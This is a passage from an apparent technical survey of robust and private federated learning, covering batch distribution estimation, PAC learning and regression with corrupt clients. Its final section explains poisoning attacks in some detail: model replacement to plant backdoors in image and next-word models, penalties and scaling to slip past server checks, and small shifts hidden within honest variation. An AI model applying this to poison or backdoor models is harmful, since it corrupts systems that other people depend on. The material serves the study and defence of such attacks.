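A fraction α of corrupt batches at distance r adds about αrᵗ to the moment. The bound on the moment therefore limits r to order α^(−1/t)·√(t/m), and the shift in the mean, αr, to order α^(1−1/t)·√(t/m). With t = 2, the limit on the shift is of order √(α/m). Jain and Orlitsky's filter achieves a smaller error using only variances because it limits the excess over the predicted variance, which is a much tighter condition than a fixed cap on the whole variance. Chen and colleagues instead use larger t, and setting t to log(1/α)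 gives an error of order α√(log(1/α)/m), plus ω when honest clients differ.

Finding such a set of batches means solving a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, which is NP-hard in general. The sum-of-squares method relaxes the problem by computing a table of values for low-degree products of the unknowns. The table must be consistent with the constraints in every test that uses only low-degree polynomials, but it need not come from an actual solution. If a proof using only low-degree steps shows that every actual solution has a mean close to p, the same proof applies to the table, and the server can take its estimate from the table.

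For fixed t, the running time is polynomial, but for t = log(1/α), both the running time and the number of batches are polynomial in k^(log(1/α)). This quantity is above 10¹⁸ when k = 10,000 and α = 1%, so Jain and Orlitsky's filter is the better choice for a general distribution.

The sum-of-squares method has an advantage when the distribution has a known shape. Chen and colleagues describe a seller who wants to estimate a demand curve over a long list of prices from groups of customers, and who may know roughly how demand changes with price. Many familiar shapes, including monotone and log-concave distributions (a class that contains the bell curve), are close to a piecewise polynomial with s pieces of degree at most d. For these, the number of batches needs to grow only with powers of log k, s and d, whereas the general problem requires growth proportional to k.

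The saving comes from checking fewer subsets. If the true distribution and the estimate are both simple curves, one lies above the other on only a few intervals, so the server can ignore subsets made up of many separate intervals. Chen and colleagues express this restriction through Haar wavelets, step-shaped functions that can represent a union of a few intervals with few terms. The method needs values with a meaningful order, such as prices or ages, so it does not suit the words typed on a phone keyboard.

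*Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2020) combines this restriction with Jain and Orlitsky's variance correction. Its polynomial-time algorithm reaches an error of order ω + α√(log(1/α)/m) with about s²d²·log³(k)/α² batches, ignoring further logarithmic factors. For a million possible values, this is fewer than the k/α² batches of the general problem if s × d is below about 19, ignoring constants. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of sd/α² batches. The algorithm in a concurrent paper by Jain and Orlitsky needs a number of batches that grows linearly with sd and does not depend on k, but does grow with √m and 1/α³.

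Chen and colleagues also simplified the filter. Their version gradually lowers the weights of suspicious batches. It scores each batch by its contribution to the relaxed gap, without rounding the solution of the semidefinite program to an actual subset. They show that the rounding step is unnecessary for general distributions too.

### A certificate that no subset has a large gap

Jain and Orlitsky's filter searches for the worst subset. Kamath and colleagues instead look for a short proof, or certificate, that no subset has a large gap. The certificate is a list of k numbers λ₁, …, λₖ, one for each word, with a small total. It is valid if subtracting D from the diagonal matrix of these numbers gives a positive semidefinite matrix, which means that multiplying the result by any vector on both sides never gives a negative number.

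Each subset has a vector of signs, with +1 for words in the subset and −1 for the others. Multiplying D by this vector on both sides gives four times the gap. Doing the same with the diagonal matrix gives λ₁ + … + λₖ, because every sign squared is 1. The gap is therefore at most a quarter of this total for every subset, so k numbers replace 2ᵏ separate checks. For example, with two words and a gap of g, the list (2g, 2g) is a valid certificate, and its total of 4g gives an upper bound of g.

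With enough clients, honest data have a good certificate. A version of Grothendieck's inequality, the result behind Alon and Naor's rounding, implies that the best certificate gives a bound at most about 2.3 times the largest gap.

The full algorithm must find a certificate even though some batches are corrupt. It sets up a system of constraints whose unknowns include a decision to keep or discard each batch, a "repaired" histogram for each client and the list of λ's. A kept client's repaired histogram must equal the one it sent, at most a fraction α of clients may be discarded, and the repaired data must have a certificate with a total of order α·log(1/α)/m. Kamath and colleagues relax this system by the sum-of-squares method, using products of at most six unknowns, so the certificate is called "degree-6". The degree stays at six however small α is, so the running time is polynomial.

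The error is of order α√(log(1/α)/m) + ω, and the required number of clients is of the same order as for the filter. The proof covers only α below an unspecified constant smaller than 5%, whereas Jain and Orlitsky's theorem covers α up to 40%. The algorithm also looks impractical as it stands. With 8,700 clients and 200 words, the repaired histograms have 1.7 million entries, and there are more than 10³⁴ products of six entries. The certificate is useful mainly for the privacy results it makes possible.

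### Turning robustness into privacy

A published estimate can reveal something about the people whose data went into it. Differential privacy limits this risk by requiring that replacing one person's data change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Person-level privacy applies this requirement to a client's entire batch. Protecting only single samples would be much weaker, since someone who typed a rare word twenty times could still stand out.

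Robustness and privacy are related because both limit the influence of any one client. Kamath and colleagues use a general method for converting robust algorithms into private ones, which Hopkins, Kamath, Majid and Narayanan developed earlier. Each candidate distribution's score is the smallest number of batches that the server must discard before a valid certificate exists with a mean close to the candidate. Replacing one person's batch changes the score by at most one, because the server can discard that batch. The algorithm then draws a candidate at random, with probability falling exponentially in ε times the score. One person can therefore change the odds only slightly, and candidates with high scores are unlikely to be drawn.

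Robustness ensures that a candidate with a low score is close to the truth. However, even though each inaccurate candidate is unlikely to be drawn, there can be so many that the algorithm often draws one of them. In k dimensions, the volume of a region grows as the k-th power of its width, so the number of clients needed to prevent this grows with k/ε.

Let τ be the target error in total variation distance. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the private algorithm needs

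N ≈ k/(τ²m) + k/(τ√m·ε) + k/ε

clients. The first term is the number needed without privacy, and the other two are the price of privacy. Suppose that k = 10,000, m = 100 and τ = 0.05. With ε = 1 the three terms are 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000, or 70,000 clients in total. With ε = 0.1 the total is 340,000. Larger batches shrink the first two terms but not the third.

This number is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. An earlier algorithm by Ghazi and colleagues also achieves it but searches an exponentially large set of candidates. Kamath and colleagues give the first polynomial-time algorithm with this guarantee.

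Approximate differential privacy allows the guarantee to fail by a small additional probability δ. The number of clients is then about

k/(τ²m) + k/(τ√m·ε) + k + log(1/δ)/ε.

In the same example with ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a billion, the total falls from 340,000 to about 250,000. Earlier efficient methods had a privacy term that multiplied k by √log(1/δ) or more, so the new bound helps most when δ is extremely small. For honest data with large batches, the server can lower the fixed term k by splitting each client's batch into several smaller ones, but this weakens the protection against corruption, which depends on the batch size.

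Without such splitting, the private algorithms also tolerate a fraction α of corrupt clients, as long as ε ≤ 1 and the target error τ is at least a constant times α√(log(1/α)/m) + ω. They require an upper bound on ω in advance. For approximate privacy, large differences between honest clients can also increase the required number of clients. The privacy guarantee covers only the published estimate, since the server running the algorithm uses every client's histogram.

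### Whether the extra logarithm is unavoidable

All the efficient methods have an extra factor of √log(1/α), which Qiao and Valiant's slow algorithm avoids. In 2020, Chen and colleagues suggested that no polynomial-time algorithm could remove this factor, because there was evidence of a similar gap in estimating the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian. Kamath and colleagues now give evidence of such a gap for the batch problem itself.

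The result concerns statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function that maps each batch to a value between −1 and 1, then learns the function's average over all batches to within some tolerance. It never sees individual batches. Many standard learning methods can work this way, though not all.

The proof divides a vocabulary of k words into pairs and picks one word from each pair to form a set hidden from the algorithm. In one case all words are equally likely, and in the other the hidden words are slightly more likely, with a total probability of ½ + Δ. In the second case, the adversary changes a small fraction of the batches so that the number of hidden words per batch has the same first t moments as in the first case. Someone who knew the hidden set could still look for differences beyond these moments, but there are 2^(k/2) possible sets, and a query designed for one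 reveals almost nothing about most of the others.

The adversary can do this for Δ up to a constant times α√(log(1/α)/m), when m is at least log(1/α). To achieve a smaller error, an algorithm needs at least e^(√k/24) queries or a query with tolerance below 2k^(−(t+1)/8). The theorem holds for every t once k is large enough, although the constant in Δ depends on t. So in general, no statistical-query algorithm with polynomially many queries and polynomially small tolerances can achieve an error of smaller order.

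An efficient algorithm might still avoid the extra factor by examining individual batches in some other way. The bound is also asymptotic. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, e^(√k/24) is only about 64 queries, which is no obstacle, but with a million words it is about 10¹⁸.

The logarithmic factor √ln(1/α) is small in practice, about 1.5 when 10% of clients are corrupt and 2.1 when 1% are. A better constant would matter far more. At α = 0.1, reducing the 100 in Jain and Orlitsky's bound to 10 would lower the batch size at which it beats the limit for pooled data from 23,000 to 230.

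## Learning classifiers and regressions from partly corrupt clients

Most federated systems train a model to predict something, such as a patient's diagnosis from test results. The simplest model is a classifier, a rule that gives each input a label. Its error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. A class of classifiers is PAC-learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if a learner with enough examples can, with high probability, come arbitrarily close to the lowest error in the class.

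When an adversary corrupts a fixed share of the examples in a single dataset, no algorithm can guarantee an arbitrarily low error, however much data it has. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, cite two classical results. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that if an adversary alters each example with probability α, no algorithm can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α). Bshouty and colleagues proved in 2002 that if the adversary chooses which fraction α of the examples to alter, no algorithm can achieve an error below 2α with probability above one half, even when a perfect classifier exists. For α = 0.2, these limits are 25% and 40%.

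Konstantinov and colleagues show that the limits disappear when the data is grouped by client and fewer than half of the clients are corrupt. The error then approaches the best possible as the batch size m grows, even if the number of clients N stays fixed.

They consider two adversaries. A fixed-set adversary controls clients it chose before anyone drew data, such as ten hospitals with hacked computers. A flexible-set adversary sees everyone's data and then picks αN clients whose data it overwrites, as in the untrusted-batches problem. In both cases, honest clients draw their examples from the same distribution.

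### Trusting clients that agree with half of the others

The learner compares clients by their discrepancy. For a classifier h, let errᵢ(h) be the share of client i's examples that h mislabels. The discrepancy between clients i and j is the largest value of |errᵢ(h) − errⱼ(h)| over all classifiers in the class. If some classifier is wrong on 10% of one hospital's patients and 30% of another's, their discrepancy is at least 0.2.

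For many classes of classifiers, m honest examples are enough to judge every classifier in the class at once. With high probability, each one's error on the sample is within some margin s(m) of its true error, and s(m) typically shrinks like 1/√m. Two honest clients therefore have a discrepancy of at most 2s(m). The learner uses this as a threshold:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of clients.
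2. Trust each client whose discrepancy to at least half of the others is at most 2s(m).
3. Pool the trusted clients' data and choose the classifier with the fewest errors on it.

Honest clients are in the majority and all lie within 2s(m) of each other, so the learner trusts all of them. It may also trust some corrupt clients, but each of these has to be within 2s(m) of at least one honest client. On such a client's data, every classifier's error is within 3s(m) of its true error. Corrupt clients supply at most a fraction α of the trusted data, so they can distort the pooled error of any classifier by at most 3α·s(m). Comparing two classifiers doubles the possible mistake, and the chosen classifier's error exceeds the best in the class by at most

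2s((1 − α)Nm) + 6α·s(m).

The learner does not need α as an input. If every client is honest, the bound is the usual one for Nm clean examples.

The variance-based filter of the previous section detects patterns across thousands of batches, each of which may be too small to be informative alone. Discrepancy filtering compares two clients at a time, so each client needs enough data to test every classifier in the class. It also requires a lot of computation. To find the classifier that does much better on client j than on client i, a server can flip all of client i's labels, merge the two datasets and search for the classifier with the fewest errors. Fifty hospitals form 1,225 pairs, and each pair requires two such searches. For many classes, even one search is intractable. Konstantinov and colleagues study only how much data the problem requires, not how much computation.

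### What honest clients gain by cooperating

If s(m) shrinks like 1/√m, the excess error against a fixed-set adversary is of order

1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m,

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the chance error for all the honest data together. The other term is the chance error of a single client, multiplied by the corrupted fraction.

Suppose 50 hospitals hold 1,000 examples each and ten of them (20%) are corrupt. The honest hospitals have 40,000 examples, so the first term is 0.005. The second term is 0.2/√1,000, or about 0.006, which makes the total about 0.011. A hospital that trains only on its own data has an error of order 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. An honest hospital therefore gains by sharing its data even though ten of the others are corrupt.

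The constants make the gain smaller. If s(m) were exactly 1/√m, the proven bound would be 0.048 for the joint classifier and 0.063 for a hospital on its own. With 50 hospitals, the joint bound is lower only while α is below about 28%. A bound may overstate the real error, so cooperation could still help when α is higher.

Against the flexible-set adversary, the second term in the rate grows from α/√m to α^(1/4)/√m. In the example, this raises the total to about 0.026, still below 0.032. Konstantinov and colleagues believe the fourth root comes from their method of proof rather than from a real advantage for this adversary.

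### Merging the data destroys the protection

Konstantinov and colleagues prove that the natural approach of pooling all the data and running a robust learning algorithm on it cannot guarantee arbitrarily small error, whichever algorithm is used. If a class contains two classifiers that agree on one input and disagree on another, then for each learner that pools the data first, there is a distribution with a perfect classifier on which that learner's error is above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability at least 1/20. This holds for every m and N, even against the fixed-set adversary. For α = 0.2 the bound is about 3%.

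The proof uses a common input and a rarer one. Suppose that one patient in eight has a certain marker, and the learner must predict whether these patients need treatment. The 40 honest hospitals have about 5,000 patients with the marker, all correctly labelled. The ten corrupt hospitals submit 10,000 records, so they can report 5,000 patients with the marker and the opposite label. The merged data then contains equal numbers of both labels for these patients, and the learner can only guess.

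If the server keeps each hospital's data separate, it has 40 hospitals that agree and at most ten that contradict them. This theorem already restricts the fixed-set adversary to corrupting whole clients, so the difference comes from the learner knowing which data came from which client. Plain federated averaging tries to minimize average error over the same merged data and offers no protection either.

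### A limit that more clients cannot remove

For the same kind of class, Konstantinov and colleagues prove that every learner, even one that uses the grouping, has an error above α/(8m) with probability at least 1/20 on some distribution, however many clients take part. With only honest data, the corresponding lower bound falls as 1/(Nm).

A much rarer marker shows why increasing N does not help. If one patient in 10,000 has the marker, about a tenth of the honest hospitals, or four of the 40, have such a patient among their 1,000. Suppose four of the corrupt hospitals each report one such patient with the opposite label, and the other six behave normally. The server then receives each label from four hospitals and can't tell which is correct. With 5,000 hospitals, it would receive each label from about 400. Larger batches help because more of the honest hospitals then have a patient with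 the marker.

The learner achieves an error of order α/√m, but this argument rules out only errors below order α/m. For α = 0.2 and m = 1,000, these are about 0.006 and 0.0002. When labels are noisy, the two nearly fair coins of Qiao and Valiant show that an error of order α/√m is unavoidable. Suppose that all patients look alike and that either 49.8% or 50.2% of them need treatment. For these values of α and m, an adversary can make the two cases indistinguishable, and choosing the wrong label adds 0.004 to the error.

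When a perfect classifier exists, the coin argument does not apply, and there is a gap between the known lower and upper bounds. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result of Qiao that gives a lower bound of order αv/m for some classes, where v measures the complexity of the class. Their own upper bound has a term of order α√(v/m). In the example, with v = 10, these are 0.002 and 0.02.

### A filter for any class of bounded complexity

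The complexity measure v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest collection of points from which a family of sets can pick out every subset. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither of two points, but no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

Jain and Orlitsky used this idea in 2020 to extend their filter beyond finite vocabularies. The earlier version made the estimate accurate on every subset of words. For a continuous quantity, such as blood pressure, there are too many subsets for any amount of data to achieve that. The general method requires accuracy only on the sets in a chosen family. If the family has VC dimension v and α is at most 0.4, then with on the order of v·log(m/α)/α² clients, the filter keeps nearly all honest batches, and the fraction of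 the remaining data that falls in each set of the family is within order α√(log(1/α)/m) of the set's true probability.

A family such as all intervals has infinitely many members, so the method first replaces it with a finite list. It picks the list so that each set in the family differs from some listed set only in a region that holds at most a share α/√m of the pooled samples. The pool includes corrupt samples, but at least half of its batches are honest, so the region holds at most a share 2α/√m of the honest samples. The method then looks for the listed set on which the batches look most corrupt, deletes suspicious batches at random as before, and repeats.

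To apply this to a classifier, Jain and Orlitsky split its mistakes into two sets: examples it labels 1 whose true label is 0, and examples it labels 0 whose true label is 1. If the cleaned data estimates the probability of every such set to within t, it estimates every classifier's error to within 2t. The classifier with the fewest mistakes on the cleaned data then has an error within 4t of the best classifier's. Its excess error is of order α√(log(1/α)/m), which is optimal up to the logarithmic factor.

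This bound has no factor of √v, unlike that of Konstantinov and colleagues, but it needs many more clients. For α = 0.2, m = 1,000 and v = 10, it needs about 2,100, ignoring constant factors. A phone keyboard has easily that many users, but a network of fifty hospitals would be too small.

The same method estimates distributions over continuous quantities. To choose among candidate distributions, the method only has to be accurate on the sets where one candidate gives higher probability than another. For many common families, including Gaussians in several dimensions, these sets have finite VC dimension.

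The general algorithm is far too slow to run because the finite list can be enormous. For v = 10 and the values above, the bound on its length exceeds 10³⁵. Jain and Orlitsky give a polynomial-time version for classifiers that take a single number and output 1 when it falls in one of a few intervals. For example, such a classifier could flag a blood test as abnormal when the value is too low or too high. This version needs about √m/α times as many clients (158 times in the example).

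### Regression, and why a corrupt majority calls for a list

In linear regression, each honest example has d inputs x and a numerical label y = w·x + noise, where w is an unknown vector of d weights and the noise has standard deviation σ. A client with many more than d examples can estimate w from its own data. Batches help most when each client has fewer than d examples, as in film recommendation, where most people rate only a few films.

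If a small fraction α of clients is corrupt, the server can adapt single-sample methods by replacing each example's gradient with a client's average gradient. Das, Jain and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* that this gives an error of order √α·σ/√m in the estimate of w. Without batches, the best possible error is of order √α·σ.

Their main subject is the case where most clients are corrupt, as may be true in crowdsourcing if most workers are careless or dishonest. Suppose only a fraction γ = 0.2 of the clients are honest. The adversary can split the corrupt clients into four groups as large as the honest one and have each group imitate honest clients with a different w. The data then support five answers equally well. No method can identify the right one, but the server can return a short list of vectors and guarantee that one of them is close to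 the true w. This is called list-decodable regression, and in this example the list needs at least five entries.

A client with honest data can choose from the list by setting aside a few of its examples and taking the vector that predicts them best. The server can't make this choice for clients unless it knows of at least one honest client.

### How batches make the problem tractable

No efficient algorithm seems to exist for list-decodable regression when each client has only one example. Das and colleagues report that the known methods that run in polynomial time for fixed γ need a number of samples of order d raised to a power proportional to 1/γ⁴. For γ = 0.2, 1/γ⁴ is 625. Evidence suggests that statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, cannot avoid such growth.

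Accuracy is also poor. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) gives a lower bound on the error for single samples that holds even with unlimited computing power. If the list has about (1/γ)ʲ entries, for moderate j, the error is at least of order σ/(γ√(j·log(1/γ))). For γ = 0.2 and j = 1, this is about 4σ, ignoring constants, and squaring the list's length lowers the bound only by a factor of √2.

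For some kinds of input, single samples are not enough to learn the regression. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2019) proves this for yes-or-no inputs, and a simple example shows why. Each person answers d yes-or-no questions at random, coded as 1 and 0. In the honest half of the data, the output y equals the answer to one particular question. In the corrupt half, y is the opposite of that answer. In the combined data, y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the answers are, so the data looks the same whichever question matters, and a useful list must contain all d possibilities. If each client instead supplies a batch of 20 examples, y matches the answer to the question that matters in all 20 or in none. For any other question this happens by chance in only about two of every million batches, so the server can find the right question at once.

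Das and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for batches of size m of order log²(2/γ)/γ or more. It returns at most 4/γ² vectors, and with high probability one of them is within order

log(2/γ)·σ/√(γm)

of the true w. For γ = 0.2 and m = 100 this is about half of σ before constants, well below the limit for single samples. The inputs of honest clients must not have very heavy tails or be close to redundant, but they need not be Gaussian. For an error of order σ, the algorithm needs on the order of d·log(d)/γ² honest batches. With 100 inputs that means about 11,500 honest clients among 58,000, again before constants.

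The algorithm searches for a w at which the average gradient is zero. The honest clients' average gradient is zero only at the true w, and it grows with the distance D from that point. Each honest client's gradient also varies by chance, by about D/√m in any direction once D is large compared with σ. The algorithm therefore looks for a cluster of clients whose gradients vary by no more than this amount, and it splits or reweights clusters whose gradients vary more.

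Suppose only a fraction γ of the clients in a cluster are honest. If their mean lies at distance r from the cluster's mean, they add about γr² to the cluster's variance, so r can be at most about D/√(γm). When m is well above 1/γ, this bound is smaller than D, and the cluster's average gradient cannot be zero unless w is close to the truth. With smaller batches the argument fails, because the corrupt clients in the cluster can cancel the honest gradient. The algorithm also caps the contribution of examples that w predicts very badly, and adjusts the cap as w changes.

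### Smaller batches at a very high price

Many clients have fewer than 1/γ examples. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reduces the required batch size by using higher moments as well as the variance. The user chooses a whole number t, and the algorithm works with batches of order t²·γ^(−6/t) examples. Its list has on the order of 1/γ entries, the shortest possible up to a constant, and its error is of order t·σ·γ^(−3/t)/√m. If t is at least 7, both the batch size and the error are smaller than those of Das and colleagues when γ is small enough.

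When the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of y·x over honest data is w, so the server can treat each client's average of y·x as a noisy estimate of w. A sum-of-squares method, like the one Chen and colleagues used for distributions, turns these estimates into a list with one entry fairly close to w. For each entry, the server then subtracts that entry's predictions from the outputs and runs the method again on the residuals. Each of these further rounds at least halves the error of the best entry.

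Without pruning, the list would grow by a factor of about 1/γ in every round. The server keeps a candidate only if it fits about a γ fraction of the batches better than any distant candidate does. Two distant candidates can't both be the better fit for the same batch, so only about 1/γ clearly different candidates can remain.

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires the higher moments of the inputs to be bounded in a way that a sum-of-squares proof can verify. Gaussians and some other well-behaved distributions meet this condition, but it is much stronger than the one Das and colleagues impose. The number of batches needed grows like (td)^O(t). In the detailed proof the main factor is (4td)^(8t), which for 100 inputs and t = 7 gives more than 10¹⁵⁰ batches. Nobody could run the algorithm with these parameters, but the result shows that learning is possible in principle with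 batches smaller than 1/γ. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that batches much smaller than log(1/γ) are too small for any algorithm of comparable complexity.

### Honest clients in several groups

When most clients appear corrupt, they may just have different tastes. Suppose film viewers fall into several groups, each with its own weights w. From one group's point of view, all the others are corrupt, so a list-decoding algorithm finds the weights of every group whose share of clients is at least γ. But the other viewers are not trying to deceive anyone, and a method that uses this fact can work with much less data.

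*Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (Jain, Sen and colleagues, 2023) uses many tiny batches of at least two examples each and a few medium ones. To find every group that makes up at least a fraction β of the clients, its algorithm needs about d/β² tiny batches. Each medium batch needs about 1/√β examples, or √g if there are only g groups and √g is smaller. When β is 1/16, the first of these sizes is four examples, whereas the algorithm of Das and colleagues would need at least 16, ignoring constants and logarithms in both cases.

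The algorithm picks one medium batch as a guide and improves an estimate of its group's weights by gradient descent. Each step has three parts:

1. From each tiny batch, take the gradients of two separate examples and multiply them to form a d × d matrix. Their chance errors are independent and average out over many clients, so the sum of these matrices reveals the few directions in which the groups' gradients point.
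2. Looking only at those directions, compare each medium batch with the guide and keep the ones with similar gradients.
3. Average the gradients of the batches that remain, and move the estimate accordingly.

Repeating this with different guides produces a list of about 1/β vectors. To find a good vector in the list, a new client needs a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. The groups can have different input distributions, and their weights can be arbitrarily close together.

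Jain and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 16 groups, 100 inputs and 256 medium batches of 4 to 32 examples. Their method predicted new clients' outputs more accurately than a 2020 method that assumes every group's inputs follow the same Gaussian distribution. When the input distributions differed between groups, the older method failed completely, while the new one did about as well as before.

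The theorem allows some groups to have outputs that follow no linear rule. However, every client must draw its examples independently from some distribution with inputs of limited size, which a real adversary would not do. Jain and colleagues name as an open problem the case where a fraction of batches are arbitrarily corrupt, which lies between their setting and list-decodable regression.

Later work addresses related problems. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) covers the simpler task of estimating each group's mean when some clients are corrupt. Even a small corrupted fraction can outnumber one of the groups. The method uses each client's own data as verified samples, and its filter ensures that a corrupt point can affect only one group if the groups are far enough apart. *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models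 under partial corruptions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every client fits a model of all the groups and that only some parts of its answer may be corrupt. The server matches the parts across clients and filters each group separately, which works if most clients' estimates for that group are genuine.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) comes closest to handling regression when clients differ from one another and some are corrupt. The clients learn a shared nonlinear transformation of the inputs, using a robust aggregation rule, and each client then fits its own linear weights to the transformed inputs. Clients no longer have to fall into groups, but part of the error shrinks only as each client gets more examples. Two examples per client are enough for the tiny batches of Jain and colleagues, but would be too few here for a client to fit its own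 weights.

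## What faulty and malicious clients can do to training

The harm a corrupt client can do over many rounds of training depends on what the client controls and on what the person behind it knows and wants.

### Faults and attacks

Each part of a client's contribution can go wrong by accident or on purpose.

| Part of the contribution | Innocent fault | Deliberate version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broken sensor, mislabelled records | Data poisoning |
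| Update | Numerical error, garbled transmission, crash | Model poisoning |
| Claimed batch size | Records counted twice | Inflated weight in the average |
| Identity | One person with several phones | Fake clients |

Malicious clients can attack training through data poisoning, where they follow the protocol but train on corrupted data, or through model poisoning, where they alter the update itself. The term "Byzantine client" covers both kinds of attacker, as well as any client with an accidental fault.

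Accidental faults usually do less harm than malicious clients because they rarely push the model in the same direction. A miscalibrated scanner in one hospital, for example, has a different effect from a coding mistake in another. The exception is faults with a common cause. If a software release gives every phone of one type the same wrong reading, the errors look like a coordinated attack to the server.

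Ordinary faults can harm training. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested two attacks that resemble such faults, with 20 of 100 clients corrupt. In the first, the corrupt clients sent random numbers with the same mean and spread as real updates. In the second, they trained on images with consistently wrong labels, with 0 swapped for 9, 1 for 8 and so on. The server used the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. On handwritten digits, both attacks raised the error rate only from 6% to 7%. On images of tissue from cancer patients, random numbers raised it from 17% to 25%, and wrong labels raised it to 37%.

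A client can raise its weight in federated averaging by overstating its batch size. If 99 clients hold 1,000 examples each and one client claims 99,000, that client gets half the total weight. Adding fake clients also raises an attacker's total weight, and it increases the corrupted fraction α that a robust rule has to withstand. Fake accounts are easy to create on many platforms. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) cites Facebook's removal of around 6 billion of them in 2019 alone.

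Attackers differ in what they know. In the worst case, the attacker sees every honest client's data and update and knows the server's aggregation rule. A weaker attacker sees only the clients it controls, and the weakest has a single device and the global models that the server sends it.

Attackers also differ in their aims. An attacker may want to make a competitor's model useless, or to make a recommendation model favour a particular product or opinion. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, regard stopping the training as the less interesting aim, since the attacker gains nothing afterwards and the server will notice and respond. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker chose and leaves ordinary accuracy high.

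### One update can move an average anywhere

Suppose that n clients take part in a round with equal weights, and the server adds the average of their updates to the current model wₜ. A corrupt client that wants the next model to be x can send

Δ = n(x − wₜ) − (the sum of the other clients' updates).

When the server takes the average, the other updates cancel and the new model is exactly x. The formula works for any x, so a single client can completely control a plain average.

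The attacker normally can't see the other updates, but it may not need to. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that honest updates largely cancel one another once the model is close to convergence. The attacker can then leave out the last term and send n(x − wₜ), which is its preferred change multiplied by the number of clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. If the server moves the model by only part of the average, the multiplier must be larger. An attacker who doesn't know the right multiplier can raise it a little each round and check whether the attack has worked.

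### Backdoors on rare inputs

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used model replacement to plant backdoors in two models. One was an image classifier trained by 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted it to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. The other model predicted the next word in Reddit posts and was trained by about 83,000 clients, with 100 taking part in each round. The attacker wanted it to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as ending "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

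One corrupt client in one round was enough to insert a backdoor that worked almost every time immediately after the attack, without reducing accuracy on the main task. When the client merely trained on poisoned data and sent an ordinary update, the attack failed because averaging diluted the update.

The backdoor then faded, often slowly, as honest clients continued to train. Honest updates correct the model only on inputs like those in honest clients' data. In the word model, 94% of the parameters belonged to vectors that represent single words, and a client changed only the vectors for words in its own posts. If few people write about Astoria, hardly any honest updates affect a backdoor that involves it. Backdoors with a common opening such as "like driving" disappeared sooner, though even a poor backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. The green-car backdoor also faded sooner than the striped-wall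 one, probably because green cars look more like the cars in honest clients' images.

The image experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because only corrupt clients had pictures with the chosen feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that the attack still succeeds when honest clients have similar pictures, but that the model loses the backdoor faster.

An attacker with more clients gets more chances to take part in training and renew the backdoor. Over 100 rounds of image training, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. In word prediction, 0.01% of the clients, about eight, gave the backdoor an average success rate of 50%. The paper gives the number a data poisoner would need as 400 clients (about 0.5%) in the introduction, but as 2.5% (about 2,000) in the results. By either figure, control over the update made each corrupt client at least 50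 times as effective.

A server that can inspect updates can easily spot one that has been multiplied by 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the attacker's training for anything the server might flag as unusual, such as a large distance from the current model. If the server only limits the size of updates, the attacker can train the backdoored model without this penalty and then scale the update up to the limit.

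*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* is a 2018 study of small models, and later work has not treated one-shot replacement as the main danger. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as highly effective but less realistic in practice than building up the backdoor over many rounds. The slower attack needs no special access, but if only one client carries it out, the backdoor may disappear between the rounds in which that client participates.

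### Small shifts inside the honest spread

Honest updates differ from one another, and an attacker can hide within these differences. In an attack by Baruch and colleagues, each corrupt client computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every parameter across clients, then reports μ + zσ for each parameter, with z small enough that some honest clients lie further out. For example, with 24 corrupt clients out of 50, the false value becomes the median if two honest clients lie beyond it. About 4% of a bell curve, or two clients in 50, lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so z can be 1.75.

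The attacker doesn't need to see the honest clients' updates. When all clients draw from the same data, a few corrupt clients can estimate μ and σ from the updates they would have sent if they were honest.

Measuring the distance between whole updates does not expose the attack. If a model has d parameters, each with standard deviation σ across honest clients, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². If the false update is shifted from the honest mean by z standard deviations in every parameter, its squared distance from an honest update is about (1 + z²)dσ². At z = 1 the two distances are equal. The corrupt clients also all send the same update, so a rule that selects the update with the closest neighbours may well choose a corrupt one.

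A single small shift would do little, but the attacker repeats it in the same direction every round, while honest chance errors vary in direction and partly cancel. With 12 corrupt clients out of 51 and z = 1.5, a plain average shifts by about 0.35σ per round, while the chance error is about 0.12σ. If nothing corrected them, the shifts would add up to 35σ after 100 rounds and the chance errors to only about 1.2σ. However, honest clients' gradients at the displaced model point towards a better one, so the model tends to settle where these gradients cancel the attacker's shift. That point can still be far from the best solution.

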